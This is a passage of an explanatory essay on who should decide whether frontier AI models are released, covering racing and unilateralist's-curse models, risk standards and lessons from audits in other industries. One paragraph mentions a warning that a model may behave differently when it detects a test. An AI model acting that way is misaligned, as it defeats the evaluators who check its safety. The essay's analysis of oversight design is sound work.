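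By this arithmetic, a single decider would make a mistaken release less likely even if it were no wiser than the companies. If one body ruled for all five and was wrong 10% of the time, as each of them is, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 41% to 10%. A majority vote among the five would bring it below 1%. Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as one remedy, but they note that the people able to act may not be the ones who should vote. Two firms out of three might favour a release that almost all of the millions of people affected would oppose. Some firms will also have stayed out of the business because they thought the technology a bad idea, so they would have no vote.

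Companies that can't consult each other could be more cautious. In one version of the model, a lone decider should act whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero, but if there are four deciders, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. To set its threshold, a company would need some idea of how many others face the same choice.

This assumes that the companies make independent mistakes. If they share tests, training data and assumptions, their errors will be correlated. With perfect correlation, all five are wrong together 10% of the time, so the chance of at least one mistaken release falls from 41% to 10%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their underlying judgments, the chance is about 29%.

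Correlated errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less reassuring. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated advisers who were each right 70% of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in twenty million cases. With a correlation of 0.5, they were all wrong about once in 66. Companies may have this problem if they use AI to help judge risks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An outside reviewer who repeats a company's tests with the company's tools will also add less than an independent reviewer would.

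### Racing for first place

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that companies care a great deal about who acts first, whereas Bostrom's well-meaning companies don't mind. In the paper's model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

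A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. At zero a team is happy for anyone to win, and at one a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team then picks the best level of safety given what the others are doing. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least as large as e × n. With μ and e both at one, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80% of the time. Halving the enmity removes the danger with two teams and reduces it to 60% with five.

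If the two teams in the model know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a close race tempts the leader to take fewer safety precautions. This complicates the case for disclosure, since a company that publishes its progress informs its rivals as well as its critics. Showing some evidence to an outside body in confidence may be safer.

The model assumes one race with one winner, no regulator, and no chance to learn from small accidents. Real developers release a series of AI models and often catch up with each other in months. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the basic temptation to cut back on safety to win is plausible, and some companies' safety rules contain clauses that relax them when rivals move. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams or agreeing on limits, but one company acting alone can't change the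 number of rivals or how they feel about it.

### A model of the Mythos release

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer chooses how many weeks to give defenders a new AI model before attackers can get it. The developer can also release the model to everyone at once or withhold it from everyone. Defenders then race to fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

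The race favours attackers because they only have to find a flaw and write an attack, while defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Attackers can also work backwards from the repair to the flaw. Each step has a fixed weekly chance of success. With Mythos, the chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an attack, 31% for writing a repair and 37% for testing it. An attacker therefore needs about seven weeks on average, and a defender needs about ten to ship a repair. An attacker with the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, would need nearly twelve weeks, so a defender with Mythos would on average finish ahead of that attacker but behind one who also has Mythos.

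Giving each new model to both sides does little for defenders. Between GPT-4o and Mythos, attacks become about a quarter more frequent, while defenders' losses hardly change. Withholding a model from both sides gives neither a head start either. For Mythos, when there are two flaws, the best policy is to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks, which makes attacks about a fifth less frequent than under immediate public release.

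Early access for defenders is better supported than the specific wait of 24 weeks. Five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from test results. When Landolt and colleagues varied those estimates, assuming a single flaw, early access was still best for Mythos in 95% of trials, but the typical wait was 12 weeks. Nobody knows what a week's delay costs the developer, so they chose a cost from the range in which the best length of wait isn't obvious.

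The developer in this model also counts the defenders' losses in full, unlike the company in the release inequality. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer's private costs could lead it to choose too short a wait. They leave competition between developers for later work, but if a rival publishes a similar model in week six, most of the head start disappears.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds a regulator, who decides how open an AI model must be to count as open source and the penalty for models that fall short. One company builds a general model, and another adapts it for a special purpose. Whether a higher penalty or a stricter definition changes the first company's release strategy depends on how good its model already was.

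### What can go wrong when an outsider decides

An outside decision-maker doesn't collect the company's profit, but it usually knows less about the model than the company does. Suppose an agency must rule on two companies' models that look identical to it. One has a 0.1% chance of disaster and the other has a 1.9% chance, with all other figures as before. Both companies would release. Society would gain $6 billion from the safer model and lose $12 billion from the riskier one. An agency that knows only the average risk, 1%, would refuse both. Society would be $6 billion better off than if the companies decided, but it would miss the $6 billion gain from the safer model.

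Officials also have interests. A regulator may be captured, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it oversees. It would then in effect weigh the company's costs and benefits instead of society's, and regulation would add paperwork without preventing bad releases. A captured regulator might also refuse a newcomer's safe model to protect an established firm. An official who expects blame for a disaster but no credit for a useful product will refuse too many releases. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that both courts and regulators make mistakes, and find that regulation can still sometimes improve outcomes. Whether it does depends partly on how competent the courts and regulators are.

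Requiring approval from more outside bodies can make wrongful refusals more common. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. If five bodies must all approve a good release and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, at least one will block it 41% of the time. This is a reason to let many bodies see the evidence but give few of them the power to block a release.

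The cost of delay is easier to estimate. Waiting 90 days for a review would lose about a quarter of the first year's $7 billion in profit and benefits, or $1.7 billion. The review would have to cut the chance of disaster by at least 0.17 percentage points to be better than an immediate release, and from 1% to about 0.5% to make the release worthwhile. For a model with a 0.1% risk, the wait would cost more than the expected harm of $1 billion. A long review of every model would therefore be wasteful, and a regulator needs a cheap way to pick out the dangerous ones.

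### Four standards for acceptable risk

A decider, whether a company or an agency, also needs a standard. The four main candidates disagree about the example:

| Standard | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Can the model do something that the rule names in advance? | Halt or add safeguards if it can, whatever the profit |
| Numerical risk threshold | Is the chance of a given harm above a fixed limit? | Refuse if the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, since 1% is 100 times higher |
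| Cost-benefit comparison | Do profit and benefits exceed expected harm? | Refuse at $7 billion against $10 billion, but approve with the $400 million safeguard |
| Marginal risk | How much harm does the release add to what rivals already make possible? | Possibly approve, if rivals already create most of the risk |

Other industries often set numerical limits on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. These limits cover far smaller harms than a trillion-dollar disaster, so a limit for AI should arguably be stricter. But a fixed limit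 ignores benefits. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the expected harm in the example is only $0.1 billion, and society would gain from releases with risks well above that limit.

Koessler and colleagues think risk limits are better in principle than capability thresholds, but that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on risk limits. They recommend using a risk limit to help choose capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the thresholds, which are easier to test. For example, a regulator might work out which hacking skills would push the risk over the limit and test for those skills. Some laws define a catastrophe by a number of deaths or a sum of damage, which sets a minimum for L but no maximum for p.

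Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to letting companies set their own thresholds. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google itself had chosen the threshold, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided how to respond. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk limits, but encourage companies to start experimenting with them now.

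Marginal risk is the standard most favourable to release. Suppose rivals' models already create a 0.8% chance of the same disaster, and the new release raises it to 1%. The release adds 0.2 percentage points, or $2 billion in expected harm, and passes easily against $7 billion in benefits. The comparison is fair only if it also counts just the benefits the release adds. If users could get most of the $5 billion from rivals' products, only the remainder should count. Marginal risks can also accumulate. If five companies each add 0.2 points, and each judges its own addition small, the total reaches 1% without anyone having decided that 1% was acceptable.

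### When nobody knows p or L

The example gives a clear answer because its numbers are invented. For a real frontier model, one expert might put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and another at 10%, and the calculation can't show which is right. With the other figures unchanged, society would gain $6.9 billion on the first estimate and lose $93 billion on the second.

Once the harm, L, exceeds what the company can pay, its expected liability stays the same however large the harm becomes. A company with $50 billion in assets has the same expected liability whether L is $100 billion or $10 trillion. It therefore has no financial reason to find out which figure is right, although the answer could change whether society should want the release. That is a good argument for having somebody else pay for research into the size of possible disasters.

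The inequality describes an incentive and can't predict what a particular company will do. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general sale, though a company interested only in the first year's profit might well have sold it. It may have been protecting its reputation and later sales, or it may have cared about the victims. The models are consistent with both explanations. The difference matters because a concern for reputation may not last if customers start to prefer a bolder rival.

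Who estimates the risk may also matter more than which standard is used. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, lowering the estimate of p from 1% to 0.6% turns society's expected loss of $3 billion into an expected gain of $1 billion. Risk estimates are so unreliable that an outsider would struggle to show that the lower figure was wrong.

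## Experiments and statistical studies of outside checks in other industries

Checking a company's own estimate of risk is difficult in AI, as it is in any industry where a business supplies the evidence about its own conduct or pays the person who does. Researchers have studied this problem in factories, workplaces and bond markets, which have enough firms to compare one kind of check with another.

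### Auditors whom factories hire

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200; taking proper readings at a textile factory cost around 40,000.

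Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They picked about half at random and changed four things over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report showed.
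3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst earned 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Towards the end, the engineers also rechecked a sample of these factories, without telling the auditors that they might. Their auditors had reported 7% of factories as over the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the law.

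The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

Factories also polluted less, though this result is weaker. Six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to, puts the fall at 28% for air and water pollutants in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But in the original paper, the fall in air pollution is too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories account for part of the average fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

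The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the way the regulator punished violations. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. When a factory exceeded a limit by less than 50%, the regulator did so less than 10% of the time. A factory slightly over the limit therefore risked little if its pollution was reported honestly.

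The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every auditor in the new system got it at the same time. Roughly three in ten factories filed no audit in a given year, some because they were exempt or had closed. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors they check. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

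Gujarat adopted much of the design in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, and factories pay a fixed price. 3ie, which funded the evaluation, adds that academic auditors recheck the work. So a state agency could run the design, although adoption alone doesn't prove that the auditors have stayed honest.

### Who pays for the opinion

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In a summary of their work, Jiang and colleagues explain that its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Because the two agencies often rated the same bond, the researchers could compare ratings paid for by investors with ratings paid for by issuers.

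*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency that charged issuers had more business at stake.

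But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) re-examines the changes at Moody's and S&P and finds that agencies charging issuers became relatively better and faster at predicting defaults. It attributes this to the additional private information an agency gets through a contract with the issuer. If so, payment by the company under examination can both bias the examiner and help it learn more. An AI developer might likewise show more to an evaluator it chose and trusts. A law that gave evaluators access to models and records could provide that information without letting the developer choose who receives it.

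Charging investors for ratings does not remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings tended to favour the paying investor's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice it. An AI evaluator that depended on a developer's customers or rivals could have a similar problem. Gujarat's pool avoided it because auditors' fees no longer came from anyone who wanted a particular reading.

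### Inspectors with legal powers

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen. The researchers counted insurance claims rather than injuries in company records, because inspections often force companies to keep fuller records, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit.

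Levine told a congressional committee that annual injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26% after an inspection. The decline lasted at least five years. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimated effect on employment was a rise of 2.7% (95% confidence interval −0.5% to +5.8%). For sales, the interval was −8.4% to +8.8%. The study is therefore good evidence against large job losses, but it does not rule out a considerable loss of sales.

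The comparison is also less rigorous than a randomised trial. The U.S. Department of Labor noted in a review that the researchers didn't have the list from which the agency had drawn its names, so they had to match comparison firms by industry, region and size. The department therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate.

A larger federal programme selected workplaces for inspection by a real lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Selection for inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3%, and inspection itself reduced them by 4%. The result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger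 reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The lower figure covers a shorter period and doesn't adjust for the 24% of unselected workplaces that inspectors visited later anyway, which may account for some of the difference. The benefit may also vary by industry. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) used another feature of the same programme and found the clearest effects in manufacturing and weaker effects in health services.

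Johnson and colleagues calculate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where a visit would help most. A companion experiment in Gujarat also suggests that targeting matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly. Using a statistical model, they estimated that inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator had poor information but still had some idea which factories were dirty.

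Assigning auditors at random stopped factories from shopping for lenient ones. Random selection worked less well for deciding which factories to examine, because it ignored what the regulator already knew. An AI regulator could assign evaluators at random but still send more of them to the models it is most concerned about.

### Promises without penalties

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, when the industry had a poor public reputation. Members promised to follow codes of good environmental and safety practice, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't. King and Lenox compared members with non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found no sign that members were improving faster. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because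 some firms will join for the reputation without following the codes.

Lenox told Duke University's student newspaper that the whole industry was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Without a comparison with non-members, an observer would have seen members' pollution falling and might have credited the programme. An AI company's safety record needs the same kind of comparison, since models may become safer for reasons unrelated to the company's promises.

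But firms chose whether to join Responsible Care. If companies with worse problems had more reason to join for the sake of their reputation, members and non-members differed from the start, and the programme may not explain all of the gap between them. Lenox discusses this adverse selection in a 2004 review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, along with free riding by firms that leave the effort to others. The industry replied in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The 2000 study can't show whether those changes worked.

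### When having to explain a decision improves it

Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people make better decisions when they expect to have to justify them. This accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and asked when each outcome occurs. A later review, Hall (2015), lists harmful effects of accountability, including more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

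Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people know, before they decide, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and when they don't feel pressure to defend what they have already said or done. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they can just say it. A chapter in a National Academies volume on analysts similarly distinguishes between changing what people say they think and changing how they think.

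*Do the Right Thing* put experienced staff from several advertising agencies through a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, rather than the most accurate information. An AI company's safety team that answers only to executives who want to launch would face similar pressure, as would a government reviewer whose minister has publicly promised faster approvals.

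The effect of accountability also depends on what people are accountable for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning, their results, or both. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those accountable only for their results. It is hard to hold evaluators accountable for results on AI disasters, because there are few past results to judge. But evaluators could make predictions about smaller matters, such as how quickly users will defeat a safeguard, and be held accountable for those.

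These experiments mostly concern individuals making small decisions. Deciding whether to release a model involves many people and billions of dollars, so the same conditions may matter more or less than they do in a laboratory. Still, the experiments suggest that an outside review should begin before a company announces a launch date, because after that its staff have a public commitment to defend.

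### Applying the results to frontier AI

The arrangements differ in several ways at once:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Recheck | Possible consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat audits, old system | Factory | Factory | Little | Penalties on paper, though the regulator barely used the audits | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Lottery | Central pool | 20% of readings | Bonus for accurate auditors, severe penalties for the worst polluters | False reports fell by about 80% |
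| California inspections | State agency | State | Not studied | Legal enforcement | Injuries fell by 9.4% |
| S&P ratings after 1974 | Issuer | Issuer | Later defaults reveal some errors | Loss of reputation | Higher ratings, possibly with better information |
| Early Responsible Care | No required outside examiner | Nobody | None | No explicit sanction | No sign of faster improvement |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of their reform depend on one another. If auditors earn more but nobody rechecks their work, they can keep the extra money and report as before. Rechecks do little if the factory still picks its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still wins business. Assigning auditors by lottery won't help if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. This reasoning is plausible, though the trial didn't test it. A scheme for AI evaluators that copied only the central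 pool would therefore have much weaker support than one that copied the whole reform.

Frontier AI also has too few developers for a trial like Gujarat's. A lottery among 13,251 workplaces left some doubt about a 3% effect, so dividing five companies into two groups would reveal very little. A regulator could instead randomise within companies, by drawing lots to decide which evaluator examines which model. Having so few developers probably worsens the conflict of interest, because a single contract could provide much of an evaluator's income, and S&P's ratings rose where expected fees were higher. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but note that American experience shows this isn't enough without regulatory oversight. They also suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's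 business, as an AI evaluator probably would.

Disasters are too rare for researchers to measure directly whether outside checks prevent them. Suppose a check halved the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% per release. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would have to compare about 4,700 releases that had the check with 4,700 that didn't. They would need to study something more common, such as how often a second evaluator contradicts a company's test results. But in Gujarat, false reports fell by 80% while the share of readings within the limits hardly changed, so more honest reporting by AI companies wouldn't by itself prove that their models had become safer.

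Rechecks also need an agreed way to measure. Gujarat's engineers used the same methods as the auditors, at the same chimney or drain, and compared the result with a legal limit. An AI model's score on a test of hacking skill depends on the tools and time the evaluator gives it, and Rost warned that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree. A bonus for matching the second evaluator might even be harmful, because it would reward both for sharing blind spots.

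A theoretical proposal by Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention, may offer a way around this. The person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the examiner reports it. For AI, a regulator could commission a model with a known dangerous skill or a hidden fault, and pay evaluators according to whether they find it. This would test their competence as well as their honesty, although a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

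Unannounced checks are easier to copy. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their pollution filters that day, which is one reason the unannounced rechecks were useful. An AI developer can similarly prepare the version of a model that it submits for testing. An evaluator with the right to examine, without notice, whatever model staff are using that week would be more likely to see what the company actually runs.

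The biggest difference from AI is that a factory keeps running after a bad result, so a regulator can punish it for one reading and expect a better one next season. The studies of audits and inspections all rely on this kind of repetition. A company can't take back model weights once it has published them, so the check has to come before the decision to publish. The Gujarat results suggest how to get honest evidence for that decision, but none of these studies tested whether an outsider with the power to refuse would use that power well.

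## Histories of self-policing in biology, aviation, nuclear power and social media

Refusals are too rare and too varied for researchers to test in a trial. The next best evidence comes from fields where scientists or companies made the risky decisions themselves, or did much of the checking, before somebody added or tightened an outside check. In five well-known cases, the outsiders had very different powers, and some hardly used theirs.

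### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. At first the scientists themselves decided how to respond. In 1974 many endorsed a voluntary pause on some experiments, and in 1975 scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California worked out how to resume them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned their conclusions into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines sorted laboratories into four levels of containment, P1 to P4, and forbade certain experiments.

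Most members of the committee that drafted the NIH guidelines were biomedical researchers. At a public hearing, the scientist Roy Curtiss warned that people might think researchers had a vested interest in the rules, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Other critics noticed that the guidelines would not cover research done without government money. NIH could withhold grants, but that had no effect on companies funded by private investors, and Congress never passed a law to cover them.

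The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the city council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. After hearing 75 hours of testimony, the board decided unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's (*Testing 'God's Law'*, The Harvard Crimson). The council used its public health powers to make those rules law in 1977, so they bound companies as well as universities. The rules also stopped some work, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore complaining that the city forbade research he wanted to do and NIH allowed.

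Several Californian firms looked for lenient towns, but Biogen chose Cambridge in 1980, partly because the city had already fought over the technology, while neighbouring cities might still do so. Biogen helped revive the city's ordinance, which the council had repealed by accident, and negotiated an annual inspection in place of an annual permit review. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville, which had no rules. Residents objected, the city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge too. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own.

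Scheffler attributes this to predictability. A laboratory was expensive and hard to use for anything else, so lenders and landlords wanted proof that the city had approved the project. The rival explanation is that the companies wanted to be near Harvard and MIT and put up with the rules. Both reasons appear in Biogen's internal documents. The case shows that strict rules don't always drive an industry away, at least from a place that has something the industry can't easily find elsewhere.

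*Pathogen Security* credits the scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting first, and praises guidelines that NIH could update as knowledge improved. But the technique may have been less dangerous than people feared, in which case strict and lax rules would both have looked successful. NIH relaxed its guidance as scientists came to understand the risks better, according to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*. In 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of modified bacteria down a sink, which caused a political crisis for the company but no known outbreak.

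### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The scientists and their funder, NIH, had already decided that the work should happen, and the journals *Science* and *Nature* would decide whether to publish it.

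The outside check was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals held the papers back and flu researchers agreed to pause similar work. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within a few months.

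The first recommendation probably failed because it came too late. The experiments were finished, other scientists knew about them, and the government had no workable way to send the missing details only to researchers who needed them. The board's majority said it changed its position because the revised papers and new briefings made the risk look smaller and the benefits larger. Fouchier, for example, had clarified that ferrets did not die when they caught the virus through the air. If the new information was the reason, the reversal was a sensible response to evidence. Michael Osterholm, a dissenting member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

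Later rules moved the check from publication to funding. The government stopped paying for some of these experiments in 2014, and from 2017 it would fund them after a special review. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

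The replacement policy, which came more than ten months late, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research (United States Government, 2026). This is research that makes a biological agent more harmful in any of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body reviews borderline projects before an agency funds them, and should take no more than 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers have declared harmless. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*.

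Institutions that take federal money must now report privately funded work of this kind. The policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. Critics pointed out the same gap at the NIH hearing in 1976.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

In the United States, an airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design, but the FAA leaves much of the checking to the manufacturer. Congress allows this because the FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, Boeing employees checked much of the design on the FAA's behalf. Boeing still paid them, and an FAA office supervised them.

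The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea. In March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off. The two crashes killed 346 people.

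Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that had succumbed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists as one of the main factors that employees who were supposed to act for the FAA also answered to Boeing. In a simulator, one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to the plane's flight-control software and judged the outcome catastrophic. The investigators found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

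The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash even though it knew the risk. In December 2018, it estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the plane only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

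Some people blamed the airlines instead. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew which switches to use. They landed safely, but the captain didn't record the remedy in the maintenance log. Better information could have saved the next flight. But Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, and inexperience is a poor explanation because the captains of both lost planes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Others accept that Boeing and the FAA made mistakes but deny that delegation caused them. A panel appointed by the Department of Transportation took roughly this view in January 2020, when it judged the delegation system sound.

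Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and Boeing's managers face penalties for interfering with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind new critical features before it delegates decisions about them. The law also protects manufacturers' employees who report problems. Safety problems at Boeing continued, however, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. The failure was in manufacturing rather than certification, and this time the FAA quickly grounded similar planes and capped production.

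### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American utilities ran their nuclear plants under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that can order a shutdown. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December the utilities had created a second check, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They pay for it, and its board consists of senior industry executives.

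*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011) describes how INPO worked at the time. Every two years a team of about 20 inspectors, many of them on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. INPO then graded the plant from 1, the best, to 5, which triggered a shutdown. Once a year INPO's president met privately with the utilities' chief executives and revealed all the grades. Any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it there. The public never saw the grades, but the industry's mutual insurer did, and it charged safer plants lower premiums. Shavell's model had predicted that insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe precautions, and INPO's inspectors in effect observed them for the insurer.

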